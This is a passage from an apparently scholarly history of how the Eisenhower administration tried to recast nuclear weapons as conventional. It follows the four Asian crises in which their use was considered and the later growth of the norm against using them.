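Tannenwald thinks the evidence is overwhelming that a primary purpose of calling nuclear weapons ordinary was to counter revulsion toward them among Americans and the allied publics. The secret minutes of three meetings in 1953 support this. In them, Dulles attacked the false distinction between nuclear and other weapons and the taboo on using them, with no Chinese or Soviet officials listening. In October of that year Eisenhower opposed a public announcement, which is an odd choice for someone interested mainly in signaling.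 The government's spending also suggested it was serious. When Eisenhower called small atomic weapons "almost routine" at another news conference, Time commented that budget figures and production schedules had long made the intention to use them in local wars obvious.

This evidence shows that the officials sincerely wanted people to regard nuclear weapons as ordinary, but not that Eisenhower would have used them in any particular war. The State Department said in 1953 that the government was trying to make their use acceptable but had not decided to use them. Exhortation is a reasonable description of this effort, but it omits that changing what people would tolerate was itself the policy, and that agencies had orders to carry it out. As late as 1957, Radford reminded the council that the State Department had been under instructions since 1953 to convince the allies that nuclear weapons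 belonged in the arsenal.

Dulles made his last major public case in *Foreign Affairs* in October 1957. Tannenwald quotes his claim that it was "now possible to alter the character of nuclear weapons," so that using them "need not involve vast destruction." She reads this as an argument that tactical nuclear weapons should no longer count as weapons of mass destruction. But his evidence was modest. He wrote that recent tests pointed to "the possibility" of weapons whose blast and radiation would stay largely within a chosen target.

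### What the armed forces did with it

Treating nuclear weapons as conventional most affected who held them and what the military prepared to do. In the National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1953), the acting secretaries of state and defense recommended transferring all completed atomic weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission to the Defense Department. Lewis Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, pointed out in October that the president could already turn the weapons over for immediate use if national security required it. By the end of the decade the military held most of the stockpile, and the civilian custody that Truman had defended in July 1948 had lasted only a few years.

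Control over who could fire the weapons also loosened, though less. At one National Security Council meeting, Radford read out a report that would let the American commander in the Far East take whatever action he thought necessary to protect his forces. Eisenhower thought any commander had an inherent right to do this. Dulles asked whether it meant that the commander could use atomic weapons without checking with Washington. He would not have needed to ask if nuclear weapons were really like other munitions. The 1956 policy let the president authorize use in advance, and Eisenhower later did.

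The United States moved large numbers of tactical nuclear weapons to the forces in Europe that would fight under NATO's new plans. According to declassified Defense Department figures, the total American stockpile grew from just over 800 weapons at the end of 1952 to more than 12,000 at the end of 1959.

The Army also rewrote its doctrine, for a reason the administration did not expect. *A Case Study of Politics and U.S. Army Doctrine*, from the Association of the United States Army, describes the budget dispute behind the change. Eisenhower had promised to cut the defense budget by 30 percent, with 70 percent of the savings to come from Army personnel. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that a smaller Army could not deter its enemies or meet the country's treaty commitments in Europe. Radford offered a compromise in which the president would let Army commanders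 use tactical nuclear weapons whenever this would give them a battlefield advantage, and the extra firepower would make up for the missing soldiers.

Radford did not know that the Army had already studied atomic battles and concluded that every version of them needed more troops, not fewer. Soldiers who bunch together make a good target, so units have to spread out, and holding the same ground takes more soldiers. An army also needs reserves to replace units that a single explosion can destroy. Ridgway accepted the compromise and immediately had the Army put tactical nuclear weapons into its main field manual, the 1954 edition of *Operations*. He said he did this "not as a means to support or justify administration cutbacks," but as a way to fight them.

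So an army can adopt a doctrine of nuclear war without believing the argument behind it. Anyone who took the new manual as a sign that the military saw the bomb as ordinary would have been partly misled. Ridgway also had a continuity argument. In March 1954 he told a congressional subcommittee that new weapons had widened land warfare "without changing war's nature," and that the individual soldier was becoming more important. Radford thought the bomb was enough like artillery to replace soldiers, while Ridgway thought war had changed too little to do without them.

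Ridgway's successor, Maxwell Taylor, went further in adapting the Army. From 1956 it reorganized each division into five self-contained battle groups, which were meant to scatter so that one bomb could not destroy the whole division. By then Europeans had seen an estimate of what a nuclear battle would do to the people living where it was fought.

In June 1955, three months after the bullet remark, NATO air forces rehearsed an atomic war over West Germany and its neighbors in an exercise called Carte Blanche. They simulated 335 atomic explosions, most of them on German soil. The German press reported estimates of 1.7 million Germans dead and 3.5 million wounded, not counting victims of fallout.

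That comes to about 5,000 deaths per bomb, a small fraction of the toll at Hiroshima. The planners were aiming mainly at airfields and other military targets, so a defender of the doctrine could have justified many of the strikes one at a time. But Eisenhower's condition applied to each target separately and did not limit the total, so three hundred strikes could each be treated as ordinary and together kill more than a million people in West Germany. The casualty figures are rough estimates from an exercise that used no real weapons, but they undercut Dulles's claim that tactical weapons would spare civilians, at least in a country as crowded as West Germany.

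### Dulles gives ground, and the policy hardens

The argument inside the government reached a critical point on May 27, 1957, when the National Security Council considered a draft written largely as the Defense Department wanted. The draft would commit the United States to considering nuclear weapons "as conventional weapons from a military point of view" (National Security Council, 1957).

Dulles opposed much of it because of the timing, although he still believed in the goal. He said he accepted, more fully than any of his colleagues at the State Department, that nuclear weapons would inevitably be treated as conventional. But he thought world opinion was not ready for their general use in local conflicts, and that a country that used them that way would look like "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier." Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor and a close ally, felt deeply,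 on religious grounds, that this sort of weapon was wrong. Every assistant secretary of state had advised that the new policy would have a disastrous effect on opinion in his region.

Dulles also told the council that the United States had no nuclear weapons that were really limited in power, and that its "little bang weapons" were of the type that had destroyed Hiroshima. Strauss interrupted to say that weapons with 5 or 10 percent of the power of the Nagasaki bomb (roughly one to two kilotons) were now in development. They were still expensive and fairly few. Dulles replied that if so, he had not known it, and the allies certainly had not. More than two years earlier, he had told reporters about small bombs that could hit military targets without endangering civilian areas.

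The officials who wanted the stronger wording again argued about expense. Wilson did not want to develop two strategies that each cost billions of dollars. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey warned that military spending not tailored to nuclear weapons would "cost an awful lot of money." They had a point, because if the United States kept enough conventional forces to fight without nuclear weapons, it would lose most of the savings that had made the policy attractive.

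Dulles won some changes. The armed forces would use nuclear weapons to achieve "national objectives" instead of military ones. The draft had said that allies must recognize nuclear weapons as part of the arsenal, but the revised text said that the United States would continue trying to persuade them to do so. The council also dropped a sentence claiming that using nuclear weapons in a limited war was unlikely by itself to lead to a general nuclear war. Eisenhower restricted the idea of local war to "less developed areas of the world," because he thought that fighting in Berlin, and probably in the Near East, could not stay limited.

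But the phrase about conventional weapons survived. The 1957 policy also dropped the 1956 policy's warning against becoming so dependent on tactical nuclear weapons that a decision to intervene would practically be a decision to use them. The government's most prominent advocate of treating nuclear weapons as conventional had just admitted that the world did not accept this view, yet at the same meeting the government wrote it into policy more firmly than ever.

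Dulles retreated further in April 1958, when he met the defense secretary and the military chiefs. He said that he had originated the idea of massive retaliation in 1950 and that it had worked for eight years, but that a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union might now make the whole northern hemisphere uninhabitable. Allies were beginning to doubt that the United States would start one for their sake. Dulles doubted it too, and thought the president would not order the bombing of the Soviet Union unless a Soviet attack on Europe was clearly all-out. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, answered that Eisenhower had consistently said over the past three years that he would authorize nuclear weapons when national security required them. Dulles replied, in effect, that what a president thinks he will do is different from what he would do when the moment came.

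Although this was a retreat from large bombs, Dulles still had hopes for small ones. At the meeting, he asked whether new weapons might make it possible to defend an area against a local attack, and why the country was spending money to develop small and "clean" (low-fallout) warheads if it had no strategy for using them. Taylor said that the Army could soon have weapons with yields from 10 tons to a kiloton, which would make such a defense possible, but he later said that it was hard to find a good use for tactical nuclear weapons, since even these would devastate the battlefield. Neil McElroy, who had replaced Wilson as defense secretary, wondered whether nuclear weapons might prove as unusable in war as chemical weapons had. The Franck Report had suggested the same comparison in 1945.

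Eisenhower was changing his tone as well. In August 1958, when advisers reported enthusiastically on new thermonuclear weapons, he said that world opinion was more powerful than the weapons "in obliging the United States to follow certain lines of policy." The following March, a reporter asked him whether the United States would use nuclear war to defend free Berlin. "I don't know how you could free anything with nuclear weapons," he answered. He may have been thinking of large weapons and a city full of civilians, so the reply does not strictly contradict the bullet remark, but he no longer seemed to be trying to get the public used to nuclear weapons.

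The military's plans were harder to change than the tone. Dulles left office in April 1959, and that summer his successor, Christian Herter, tried to loosen the language on nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of one meeting with defense officials shows how heavily the military had come to depend on these weapons. Radford, who had retired but still took part, said that the president's 1953 decision had led the armed forces to organize entirely around using nuclear weapons in any kind of conflict. American planes could not operate efficiently with ordinary bombs, and there were far too few of them for a non-nuclear air war. Rebuilding the forces to fight a limited war without nuclear weapons would take five years. McElroy added that the military could not support all the State Department's worldwide commitments unless it could use nuclear weapons as needed.

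Herter said that allies and neutral countries were no longer sure they wanted American protection if it meant nuclear war. Gerard Smith, now an assistant secretary of state, argued that the balance with the Soviet Union had changed since 1953, and that decisions made then about the structure of the forces might no longer be valid. His argument was reasonable, but the planes were still poorly suited to carrying conventional bombs. The continuity argument had started as a claim about what nuclear weapons were like. Six years of budgets had made it true in a practical sense, because the United States would now struggle to fight without them. Radford could argue from this fact without addressing morality or world opinion.

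The two departments settled the wording while still disagreeing over whether it changed policy. Gordon Gray, who had succeeded Cutler, drafted a new paragraph on nuclear weapons and balanced forces. The Defense Department would accept it if the record called it "a clarification" of existing policy rather than a change. Dillon reported in *Telegram Tocah 162 to Herter in Geneva* that he had told McElroy the State Department considered the language new policy, but that McElroy could call it a clarification as long as everyone followed the new words from then on and stopped referring to the old ones.

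According to Tannenwald, the dispute over whether planners should treat nuclear weapons as conventional was still unresolved when Eisenhower left office in January 1961. Burr recounts that on the day before the inauguration, Eisenhower and an aide showed John F. Kennedy the contents of the president's emergency satchel. One of the books inside contained the existing advance authorizations for the use of atomic weapons.

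## The doctrine in four crises, from Korea to the Taiwan Strait

Eisenhower's government considered using nuclear weapons in Korea in 1953, at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954, and in the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55 and again in 1958. Each time, China was the main adversary or the main worry, and it had no nuclear weapons. *Targeting China* (Jones 2008) points out that American planners could therefore consider limited strikes with less fear of nuclear retaliation than in a war with the Soviet Union. If nuclear weapons were going to become ordinary anywhere, it was likely to be in these places.

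A government prepares for nuclear use when it writes plans, picks targets and moves weapons into position. It authorizes use when the president, or someone he has empowered, gives the order. American officials prepared extensively in these crises, but Eisenhower never gave the order.

### Korea, 1953

When Eisenhower took office, the Korean War was a stalemate and the armistice talks had broken off. At the National Security Council meeting of February 11, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, passed on a warning from the UN commander, General Mark Clark, that the Communists had filled the neutral zone around Kaesong with troops and supplies. The zone, about 28 square miles, had been set aside for the talks. Eisenhower suggested considering tactical atomic weapons there, since the area made a good target. Bradley thought it unwise even to mention the idea to the allies yet.

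The Army doubted that atomic weapons would work on the Korean battlefield. General J. Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, told diplomats that spring that enemy troops were thoroughly dug in along 150 miles of front, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion*. He said tests the week before had shown that well-entrenched men could survive very close to an atomic explosion. He thought American forces were the better target, because they depended on the ports of Pusan and Inchon and might have to bunch up for an amphibious landing. General Hoyt Vandenberg of the Air Force wanted any atomic weapons to be used against bases in Manchuria instead.

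Paul Nitze, who was still at the State Department, described his reply to a group of civilian consultants. They had asked why his department objected to using weapons that had cost so much and that combat would test better than any proving ground. Nitze said there was no "unshakeable policy barrier," but use would cause trouble with allies and might lead the Soviet Union to retaliate in kind. If the weapons achieved little, he said, the whole stockpile would lose value. Even this practical argument treated the bomb as special, since nobody worries that a disappointing artillery barrage will make other countries less afraid of artillery.

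Eisenhower kept returning to the idea. On March 31 he told the National Security Council that there were few good tactical targets, but that atomic weapons would be worth using if they brought a substantial victory and a line across the narrow waist of the peninsula. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 143d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), he asked on May 6 whether the United States might test an atomic bomb's effectiveness on North Korean airfields. He said he had become convinced that they had to consider the bomb "simply another weapon in our arsenal," almost exactly the phrase Lilienthal had rejected in front of Truman. Bradley doubted that the airfields were suitable.

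A week later Eisenhower argued that atomic weapons might be cheaper than conventional ones against the enemy's dugouts, especially given the cost of shipping ammunition across the Pacific. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 144th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) shows that the military was unconvinced. General John Hull said that a penetrating bomb tested in Nevada had produced an effect like an earthquake, but he doubted it would destroy enough troops and supplies to justify using it.

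So the president wanted to treat the bomb as ordinary on the battlefield, and his generals raised objections. The generals were much keener on using it in a wider war. The Joint Chiefs' briefers said that no operation outside Korea could succeed without a considerable number of atomic weapons. Walter Bedell Smith, the under secretary of state, expected NATO to break up temporarily if the United States took this course, but thought the United States could rebuild the alliance after a quick victory. Eisenhower was less confident. He said many Europeans thought global war was worse than surrender to Communism, because it would obliterate their civilization.

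On May 20 the Joint Chiefs recommended a plan to expand the war, starting with the destruction of the Chinese air force. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 145th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that Eisenhower's "one great anxiety" was that Soviet bombers might attack Japan's almost undefended cities. The council adopted the plan as a "general guide" in case conditions required more action in Korea. This was far from an order to attack. Eisenhower had asked when preparations would need to begin for an operation in May 1954, but the two sides signed an armistice in July 1953.

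According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower later said that he had helped bring about the Korean armistice by warning China, through three channels, that he would lift the limits on weapons and on the area of fighting. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait*, Kulacki (2020) uses Chinese and Soviet records to dispute the claim that nuclear threats ended the war. China's leaders had decided in May 1951 to negotiate while fighting, and in July 1952 Mao Zedong told his North Korean ally Kim Il Sung that giving in to American pressure would only inflate American ambitions. These records suggest that threats could make Mao more stubborn, but they predate Eisenhower's presidency, so they do not establish why China agreed to the armistice in the summer of 1953. Schelling also thought the effect of the threats remained unclear.

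Nuclear planning became more ambitious after the fighting stopped. According to Jones, planners under the Joint Chiefs cited NSC 162/2, the new policy that made nuclear weapons as available as other munitions, to justify a large atomic offensive if China attacked again. On November 21, before the National Security Council had considered these proposals, General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, told the head of Strategic Air Command to start planning for nuclear attacks on China. Twining assured him that "use of the required number of nuclear weapons will be authorized," although that decision belonged to the president.

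Robert Bowie, Nitze's successor at the State Department, warned Dulles that some of the language could cover practically every Chinese city. When the council discussed the proposals on December 3, Radford admitted that the Joint Chiefs had not yet chosen the targets. Eisenhower sounded as belligerent as Radford, talking of hitting the Chinese wherever it would hurt most, including Peking. Dulles objected that such a war could bring in the Soviet Union and isolate the United States from its allies. At his and Eisenhower's urging, the council accepted that allied support would be indispensable in an all-out war with China. The Joint Chiefs then told Strategic Air Command to limit the number of strikes and to choose targets connected to the place where China attacked. Strategic Air Command's leaders resented these instructions.

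### Dien Bien Phu, 1954

By early 1954, more than 35,000 Viet Minh soldiers had surrounded a large French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in northwestern Vietnam, and had placed at least 100 artillery pieces on the high ground above it. They began their assault on March 13, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *United States Debate over Intervention at Dien Bien Phu*, and France asked Washington for help.

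The Army's planning division concluded on March 25 that atomic weapons could relieve the garrison, but other military offices criticized its military reasoning and warned of the likely political consequences. General Ridgway had the study shelved, as the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Army Planning Division Completes A Study* recounts. A separate Pentagon group thought three tactical atomic weapons would be enough, and The New York Review of Books reports that Radford sent word of this to Dulles. The VVA Veteran, a veterans' magazine, describes one version of the plan, in which carrier aircraft would drop Mark VII bombs, each about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, in a triangle around the base.

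The military chiefs did not even agree on a conventional air operation. When Radford asked them on March 31 whether to recommend offering France air support, Ridgway answered with "an emphatic and immediate 'No'" (Ridgway 1954, *Memorandum by Chief of Staff, United States Army*). Two days later, Twining said yes, on condition that France accept American command of the air and naval units (Twining 1954, *Memorandum by the Chief of Staff, United States Air Force*).

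Schelling reports McGeorge Bundy's suggestion that Radford and Dulles, besides wanting to save the garrison, saw the battle as a chance for "making the use of atomic bombs internationally acceptable." Schelling adds that someone who wants a barrier gone may try to remove it when little is at stake, so that it will not be in the way when more is. On this reasoning, the precedent that others feared was a reason to use the bomb. Bundy's suggestion is an interpretation of the two men's motives, but a plausible one. Dulles had told the National Security Council in October that the government must somehow remove the taboo, and Dien Bien Phu was the first battle after that in which he could have tried.

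The best record of Eisenhower's own view is a memorandum of April 30. Cutler (1954), in *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs*, summarizes the previous day's discussion among the council's planning staff about what they called "new weapons." They asked whether dropping one on Viet Minh reserves behind Dien Bien Phu would be decisive, and whether the United States could lend one to France. Some argued that holding back would convince China that the United States was afraid to use its one massive superiority. The staff also asked whether the plan would scare off potential partners, or lead Britain and France to close American air bases.

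Cutler took these questions to Eisenhower and Vice President Richard Nixon that morning. They thought an atomic weapon was very unlikely to be effective in the jungle and expected more from ordinary bombs and napalm. They also said that if the French wanted some of the new weapons, "we might give them a few." Someone wrote "question of law" in the margin. Nixon recalled in his memoirs that Eisenhower said the United States could certainly not use the bomb unilaterally.

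The National Park Service's *The Problem of Massive Retaliation* gives a much more dramatic version, in which Eisenhower tells his advisers, "You boys must be crazy," and refuses to use "those awful things against the Asians" a second time in ten years. It cites no source. If Eisenhower said this, it is the clearest moral objection any senior official made in the four crises. But in Cutler's memorandum, written the same day as the meeting, Eisenhower doubts the bomb's effectiveness and is open to giving some bombs away.

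Dulles may already have made such an offer. Georges Bidault, the French foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that Dulles asked him in Paris in late April whether France would like two atomic bombs. He said he declined because they would endanger the French troops as well. *Dien Bien Phu* (Jackson 2014) cites a senior French diplomat who also remembered the question. By August American officials were treating the story as a French misunderstanding, and a summary in *Pentagon Papers Part V B 3c* refers to what the French had been "lead to believe." The two French recollections make it likely that Dulles mentioned atomic bombs, but he may have been exploring an idea rather than making an offer.

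Eisenhower had other objections to intervening, with or without nuclear weapons. On April 29 he insisted that if the United States fought alone in Indochina, China would move against Korea, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Cutler's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1954) records that on May 7 he repeated that the United States would never intervene alone, and would need an invitation from the local people and a regional coalition. The garrison fell that day. Historians still disagree about whether Eisenhower chose to stay out or wanted to intervene and could not get Congress and the allies to agree.

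### The Taiwan Strait, 1954–1955

The Chinese Nationalists, led by Chiang Kai-shek, had retreated to Taiwan in 1949 but still held several groups of small islands close to the mainland. On September 3, 1954, Communist forces began shelling one of them, Quemoy. The Joint Chiefs all agreed that Taiwan could be defended without these islands, but Chiang had put his best-trained soldiers there and would not leave. Dulles called the situation "a horrible dilemma." In early 1955 the Communists forced the Nationalists out of the Dachens, farther north, and Eisenhower promised Chiang he would defend Quemoy and Matsu in return for the withdrawal.

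In Kulacki's account, nuclear preparations followed quickly. On March 6, Dulles returned from Asia and told Eisenhower that defending the islands might require atomic missiles, and Eisenhower agreed. Dulles told Walter George, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that conventional bombs could not put airfields and gun positions out of action for long because China had the manpower to rebuild them. On March 11, Eisenhower dropped guidance that called for more caution with nuclear weapons than with conventional ones and returned to the "other munitions" language of 1953. The Joint Chiefs selected roads, railroads and airfields along the coast from Ningbo to Guangzhou as targets.

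The public campaign that included the bullet remark was part of these preparations. At a National Security Council meeting on March 10, Dulles worried that "we might wake up one day" and find that public opinion had inhibited the use of the weapons, and he asked for urgent steps to create a better climate for using them. A week later Nixon told an audience in Chicago that tactical atomic explosives "are now conventional" and that American forces could not fight an effective war in the Pacific without them. He offered this as a reason for China to take the threat seriously, but he was also admitting that the government had left itself few other ways to fight.

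Dulles described the weapons differently as the plans became more concrete. He told George that they had practically no fallout. A few weeks later he warned members of Congress that fallout might kill many thousands of Chinese, and in early April he wrote that even people on Quemoy and Taiwan might not be safe if the wind blew toward them. He also told his staff that the United States could not "splurge" its limited supply of atomic weapons in one place.

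Eisenhower meanwhile refused to let the crisis grow. In April the Nationalists asked to bomb mainland airfields before China could attack, and the senior American general in Taiwan supported them. Eisenhower and Dulles decided to wait until after a conference of Asian and African countries in Bandung, Indonesia. Eisenhower said a country often has to accept heavy military disadvantages to avoid starting a war. At the conference the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, offered to negotiate with the United States, and the shelling soon subsided.

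The assault that the Americans expected in late April was not coming. On March 5 Mao had told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that preparations to take Quemoy and Matsu could take three or four years. He wanted to keep tensions high so that the United States would have to negotiate. Kulacki concludes that nuclear threats were unnecessary, and that Washington came to the brink of nuclear war by mistake. The first conclusion needs some qualification, because Mao also said that China would not attack Taiwan as long as American forces were there. American power in general may well have deterred him, even if the talk of atomic missiles added nothing. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, however, Eisenhower and his associates decided that their threats had worked, while China decided that it needed its own bomb.

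Schelling thought Dulles might have seen Quemoy as a superb opportunity to show that a nuclear weapon really could be used like a bullet. Firing a short-range nuclear weapon at an invasion fleet, or at troops on a beach with no civilians nearby, would have been purely defensive and aimed at a strictly military target. Eisenhower might have authorized it, and European allies might have approved. "The Chinese did not offer the opportunity," Schelling says. Mao was not acting to protect a norm against nuclear use, so the norm survived in 1955 partly by luck.

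### The Taiwan Strait, 1958

On August 23, 1958, after negotiations with the United States had broken down, China began a much heavier bombardment of Quemoy and tried to cut off its supplies. American commanders' plans for defending the islands relied on nuclear strikes against Chinese airfields near the coast. After the first strikes, the United States would pause to see whether China stopped, and strike again if it did not.

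Dulles asked the military chiefs whether hostile reactions, particularly from allies, might prevent the United States from using nuclear weapons anywhere except in the NATO area or in reply to a Soviet attack. If so, relying on them might be a mistake. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, answered that this was partly a war of nerves. He said the United States should hold out with conventional weapons as long as possible, but if a determined attack continued, it would have to use nuclear weapons or lose the islands and then Taiwan. He thought foreign leaders would come to see that this was in their interest.

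Burke's answer shows how the doctrine had narrowed the president's choices. Because the armed forces were organized around nuclear weapons, a president who wanted to fight a local war without using them had to ask his commanders to improvise.

Eisenhower decided that if American forces had to fight, they would begin with conventional weapons, and he kept the decision on nuclear use for himself. He also gave them a role that did not require bombing China. American warships escorted Nationalist supply ships most of the way to Quemoy, and the United States gave Nationalist pilots air-to-air missiles. The supplies got through, and in early October China announced a ceasefire.

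Kulacki probably overstates the case in saying that Eisenhower ruled out nuclear use in 1958 because the talks since 1955 had given him a better understanding of what China wanted. Eisenhower withheld authority to use nuclear weapons at the start, but the military continued to prepare nuclear strikes in case of a major assault, and the United States conspicuously sent Taiwan artillery that could fire nuclear shells. The Soviet Union, which by then had a substantial nuclear arsenal, warned that it would treat an attack on China as an attack on itself. If China had invaded, Eisenhower would have faced the choice between nuclear weapons and defeat that Burke described.

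### The reasons on record

Officials gave several kinds of reasons for holding back, and their importance varied from one crisis to the next.

| Reason | Korea, 1953 | Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 | Taiwan Strait, 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied and world opinion | NATO might break up | Partners might be frightened off | Public opinion might inhibit use | Dulles doubts that allies would tolerate use |
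| Moral objection | Dulles mentions it as an obstacle | Eisenhower's "awful things" remark, if genuine | Concern about civilian deaths from fallout | Little on record |
| Doubtful military value | Dug-in troops could survive | Ordinary bombs and napalm seemed better | Officials thought the weapons necessary | Commanders thought the weapons necessary |
| Few suitable targets | Few in Korea itself | Jungle around the base | Many along the coast | Airfields near the coast |
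| Soviet or Chinese response | Soviet attack on Japan | Chinese attack in Korea | Wider war with China | Soviet warning |
| No occasion | Armistice | Garrison fell before any coalition formed | No assault | Supplies got through |

Doubts about their military value were the main reason nuclear weapons were not used on the battlefield in Korea or at Dien Bien Phu. Those doubts had largely disappeared by the spring of 1955, during the Taiwan Strait crisis, when officials had targets they considered suitable and believed that conventional weapons would fail. Limited military value therefore does not easily explain why the bomb went unused throughout the decade.

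In every crisis, officials worried mostly about what other people would think of nuclear use, rather than about whether it was wrong. In February 1953 Dulles raised the moral problem because he wanted to overcome it, and his later warnings about fallout mixed concern about the deaths themselves with concern about the political damage they would cause. The distinction matters less than it may seem, because officials who did not think nuclear weapons were immoral still had to plan around allies and publics who did.

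Calling nuclear weapons ordinary affected preparations for their use much more than decisions to authorize it. It helped commanders plan strikes on China on a scale that Korea had never seemed to require, and it led officials to threaten nuclear use over islands that the Joint Chiefs did not think Taiwan needed. Eisenhower could call the bomb simply another weapon, but he discussed individual airfields as possible atomic targets with the National Security Council, which he would hardly have done for an ordinary air raid. In 1958, his commanders' plans assumed that he would approve the use of nuclear weapons, but he did not.

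Historians disagree about how close Eisenhower came to using nuclear weapons. Schelling said in 2013, as quoted by Kulacki, that the Taiwan crisis was "the only time the United States really might have used nuclear weapons" after 1945, and that nuclear war was more likely then than during the Cuban missile crisis. He had been less sure in his Nobel lecture, where he asked whether Eisenhower was really ready to use them and replied only that "he didn't have to." Kulacki puts the greatest danger in the spring of 1955, when Eisenhower understood least about China's aims. The plans, the targets and the advice Eisenhower received are strong evidence that the danger was serious. The evidence is weaker on what he would have done if Chinese troops had landed on Quemoy, because he usually agreed to nuclear plans and put off deciding whether to carry them out.

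## How the norm against nuclear use formed, and what explains it

While Eisenhower and Dulles were trying to get people used to small nuclear weapons, their government was testing large ones, and the tests had the opposite effect. By July 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. After the Castle Bravo test in March 1954, fallout became a worldwide worry.

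Fallout from nuclear tests weakened the continuity argument because it reached people in countries at peace, whereas a bigger explosion in a war harms more people near the target.

### Protest, a moratorium and a treaty

Opposition to the bomb began before the fear of fallout. In October 1949 people in Hiroshima broke the rules of the American occupation to hold the first rally that openly demanded the abolition of the bomb. The next year the communist-led World Peace Council circulated a petition to ban the bomb, and Tannenwald reports that 500 million people signed it. Dulles had reason to see a Soviet campaign, since the petition suited Soviet policy. China's leaders also supported it, hoping to discourage nuclear use in Korea.

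The movement that grew after Castle Bravo was harder to dismiss that way. It included the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in the United States, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain, and Pugwash, an international group of scientists. Albert Schweitzer, the physician and humanitarian, warned in radio appeals from April 1957 that more radioactivity from atomic bombs would be "a catastrophe for the human race." Some protesters sailed into the testing zones. Western governments put peace groups under surveillance, withheld information about radiation and spread pro-nuclear propaganda, some of which they knew to be false. Tannenwald credits the movement with changing how people saw nuclear weapons, from very large explosives to something closer to chemical or biological weapons. The War Department had worried in 1945 that people would make this association.

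American opinion also shifted. In 1951 a majority supported using atomic weapons in Korea, but from the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters that the United States should not use nuclear weapons first. The change may be explained by fear of fallout, or by the Soviet Union's 1955 test of a powerful hydrogen bomb, which gave Americans much more to lose in a nuclear war.

The pressure on Eisenhower is easier to document. In 1958 he told Dulles that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed the policy of massive retaliation. That year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons. The moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and in 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

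Tannenwald points out that governments had never before banned the testing of a weapon. The treaty had no minimum yield, so it banned a half-ton nuclear shot in the open air as well as another Castle Bravo. But it allowed underground testing and did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. When Johnson praised the treaty in Detroit a year later, he talked about the air people breathe and the milk children drink. Governments had accepted, for reasons of health, that nuclear explosions of every size needed their own rules.

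The countries without nuclear weapons went further. In November 1961 countries that belonged to neither Cold War bloc, by then a majority in the UN General Assembly, passed resolution 1653, which called for a ban on using nuclear weapons and equated their use with crimes against humanity. The Assembly had voted down a similar Soviet proposal in 1950. The United States consistently voted against such resolutions. The resolutions were not binding, but the nuclear powers had to keep explaining in public why they wanted to reserve the right to use the weapons.

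### Paying for an alternative

John F. Kennedy, who became president in January 1961, inherited forces that could hardly fight without nuclear weapons. In 1962 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, began a campaign to build up NATO's non-nuclear forces so that the alliance would depend less on nuclear ones. Eisenhower's officials had adopted the nuclear strategy to avoid the expense of such a buildup.

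In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Schelling thinks the crisis added to the revulsion that Kennedy and some of his key advisers felt against nuclear weapons. It also frightened both governments into taking practical steps, including setting up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow.

The Soviet response to McNamara's build-up impressed Schelling even more. Throughout the 1960s Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet they spent heavily on aircraft that could carry conventional bombs. That capability would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. Schelling calls this an unacknowledged form of arms control. Each side was paying for the ability to fight without crossing the firebreak. Strategists use that name for the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear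 weapons, which makes any crossing visible.

American officials also began putting electronic locks on warheads, so that nobody could fire one without authorization. Until then, the president's sole authority had depended largely on people following orders. According to Tannenwald, Kennedy's and Johnson's officials also blocked the development of small nuclear weapons. She adds that McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk let it be known that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first, although NATO's official strategy still threatened to do so.

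McNamara did not always treat nuclear weapons as a separate class of weapon. In his *"No Cities" Speech* of June 1962, he said that strategy in a general nuclear war should, as far as feasible, be approached "in much the same way that more conventional military operations" had been. He meant that the United States should follow an old rule of war by aiming at the enemy's forces and sparing its cities. So the official who did most to reduce reliance on nuclear weapons also argued that a war fought with them should follow older military rules. He seems to have wanted a clear line between conventional and nuclear war, and some limits that would still hold if an enemy crossed it.

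### Johnson's speech in Detroit

Johnson rejected the idea of a conventional nuclear weapon on September 7, 1964, during the election campaign. The Press' *Nuclear Arms* (1964) reported that his Republican opponent, Senator Barry Goldwater, had suggested letting NATO commanders decide when to use tactical nuclear weapons. Goldwater's running mate, William Miller, defended the idea by arguing that commanders might need to act quickly. Time's *The Fear & the Facts* reports his joke that a commander under attack might be too late if he had to phone Johnson while the president was driving at 100 miles an hour in Texas.

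Miller's joke contained a serious military argument, and Eisenhower had accepted a version of it when he authorized some nuclear use in advance. Johnson answered it by describing a full-scale war. He said the first nuclear exchange would kill 100 million Americans and more than 100 million Russians. A commander firing one atomic shell would not cause that directly, but Johnson said any use would lead down "an uncertain path of blows and counterblows." If nobody can say where that path ends, using even the smallest nuclear weapon risks full-scale war, and only the president should make that decision.

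Johnson's argument was about escalation and responsibility, and he did not say that a small nuclear weapon is wicked in itself. A campaign speech is better evidence of what a president expects voters to like than of what he privately believes, for which it is poor evidence. In 1964 Johnson expected voters to like hearing that nuclear weapons were different from conventional ones.

### Vietnam

The Vietnam War put that position under strain. The United States was fighting a country without nuclear weapons, the war was going badly, and the number of American nuclear weapons based on land in the Pacific peaked at about 3,200 in mid-1967.

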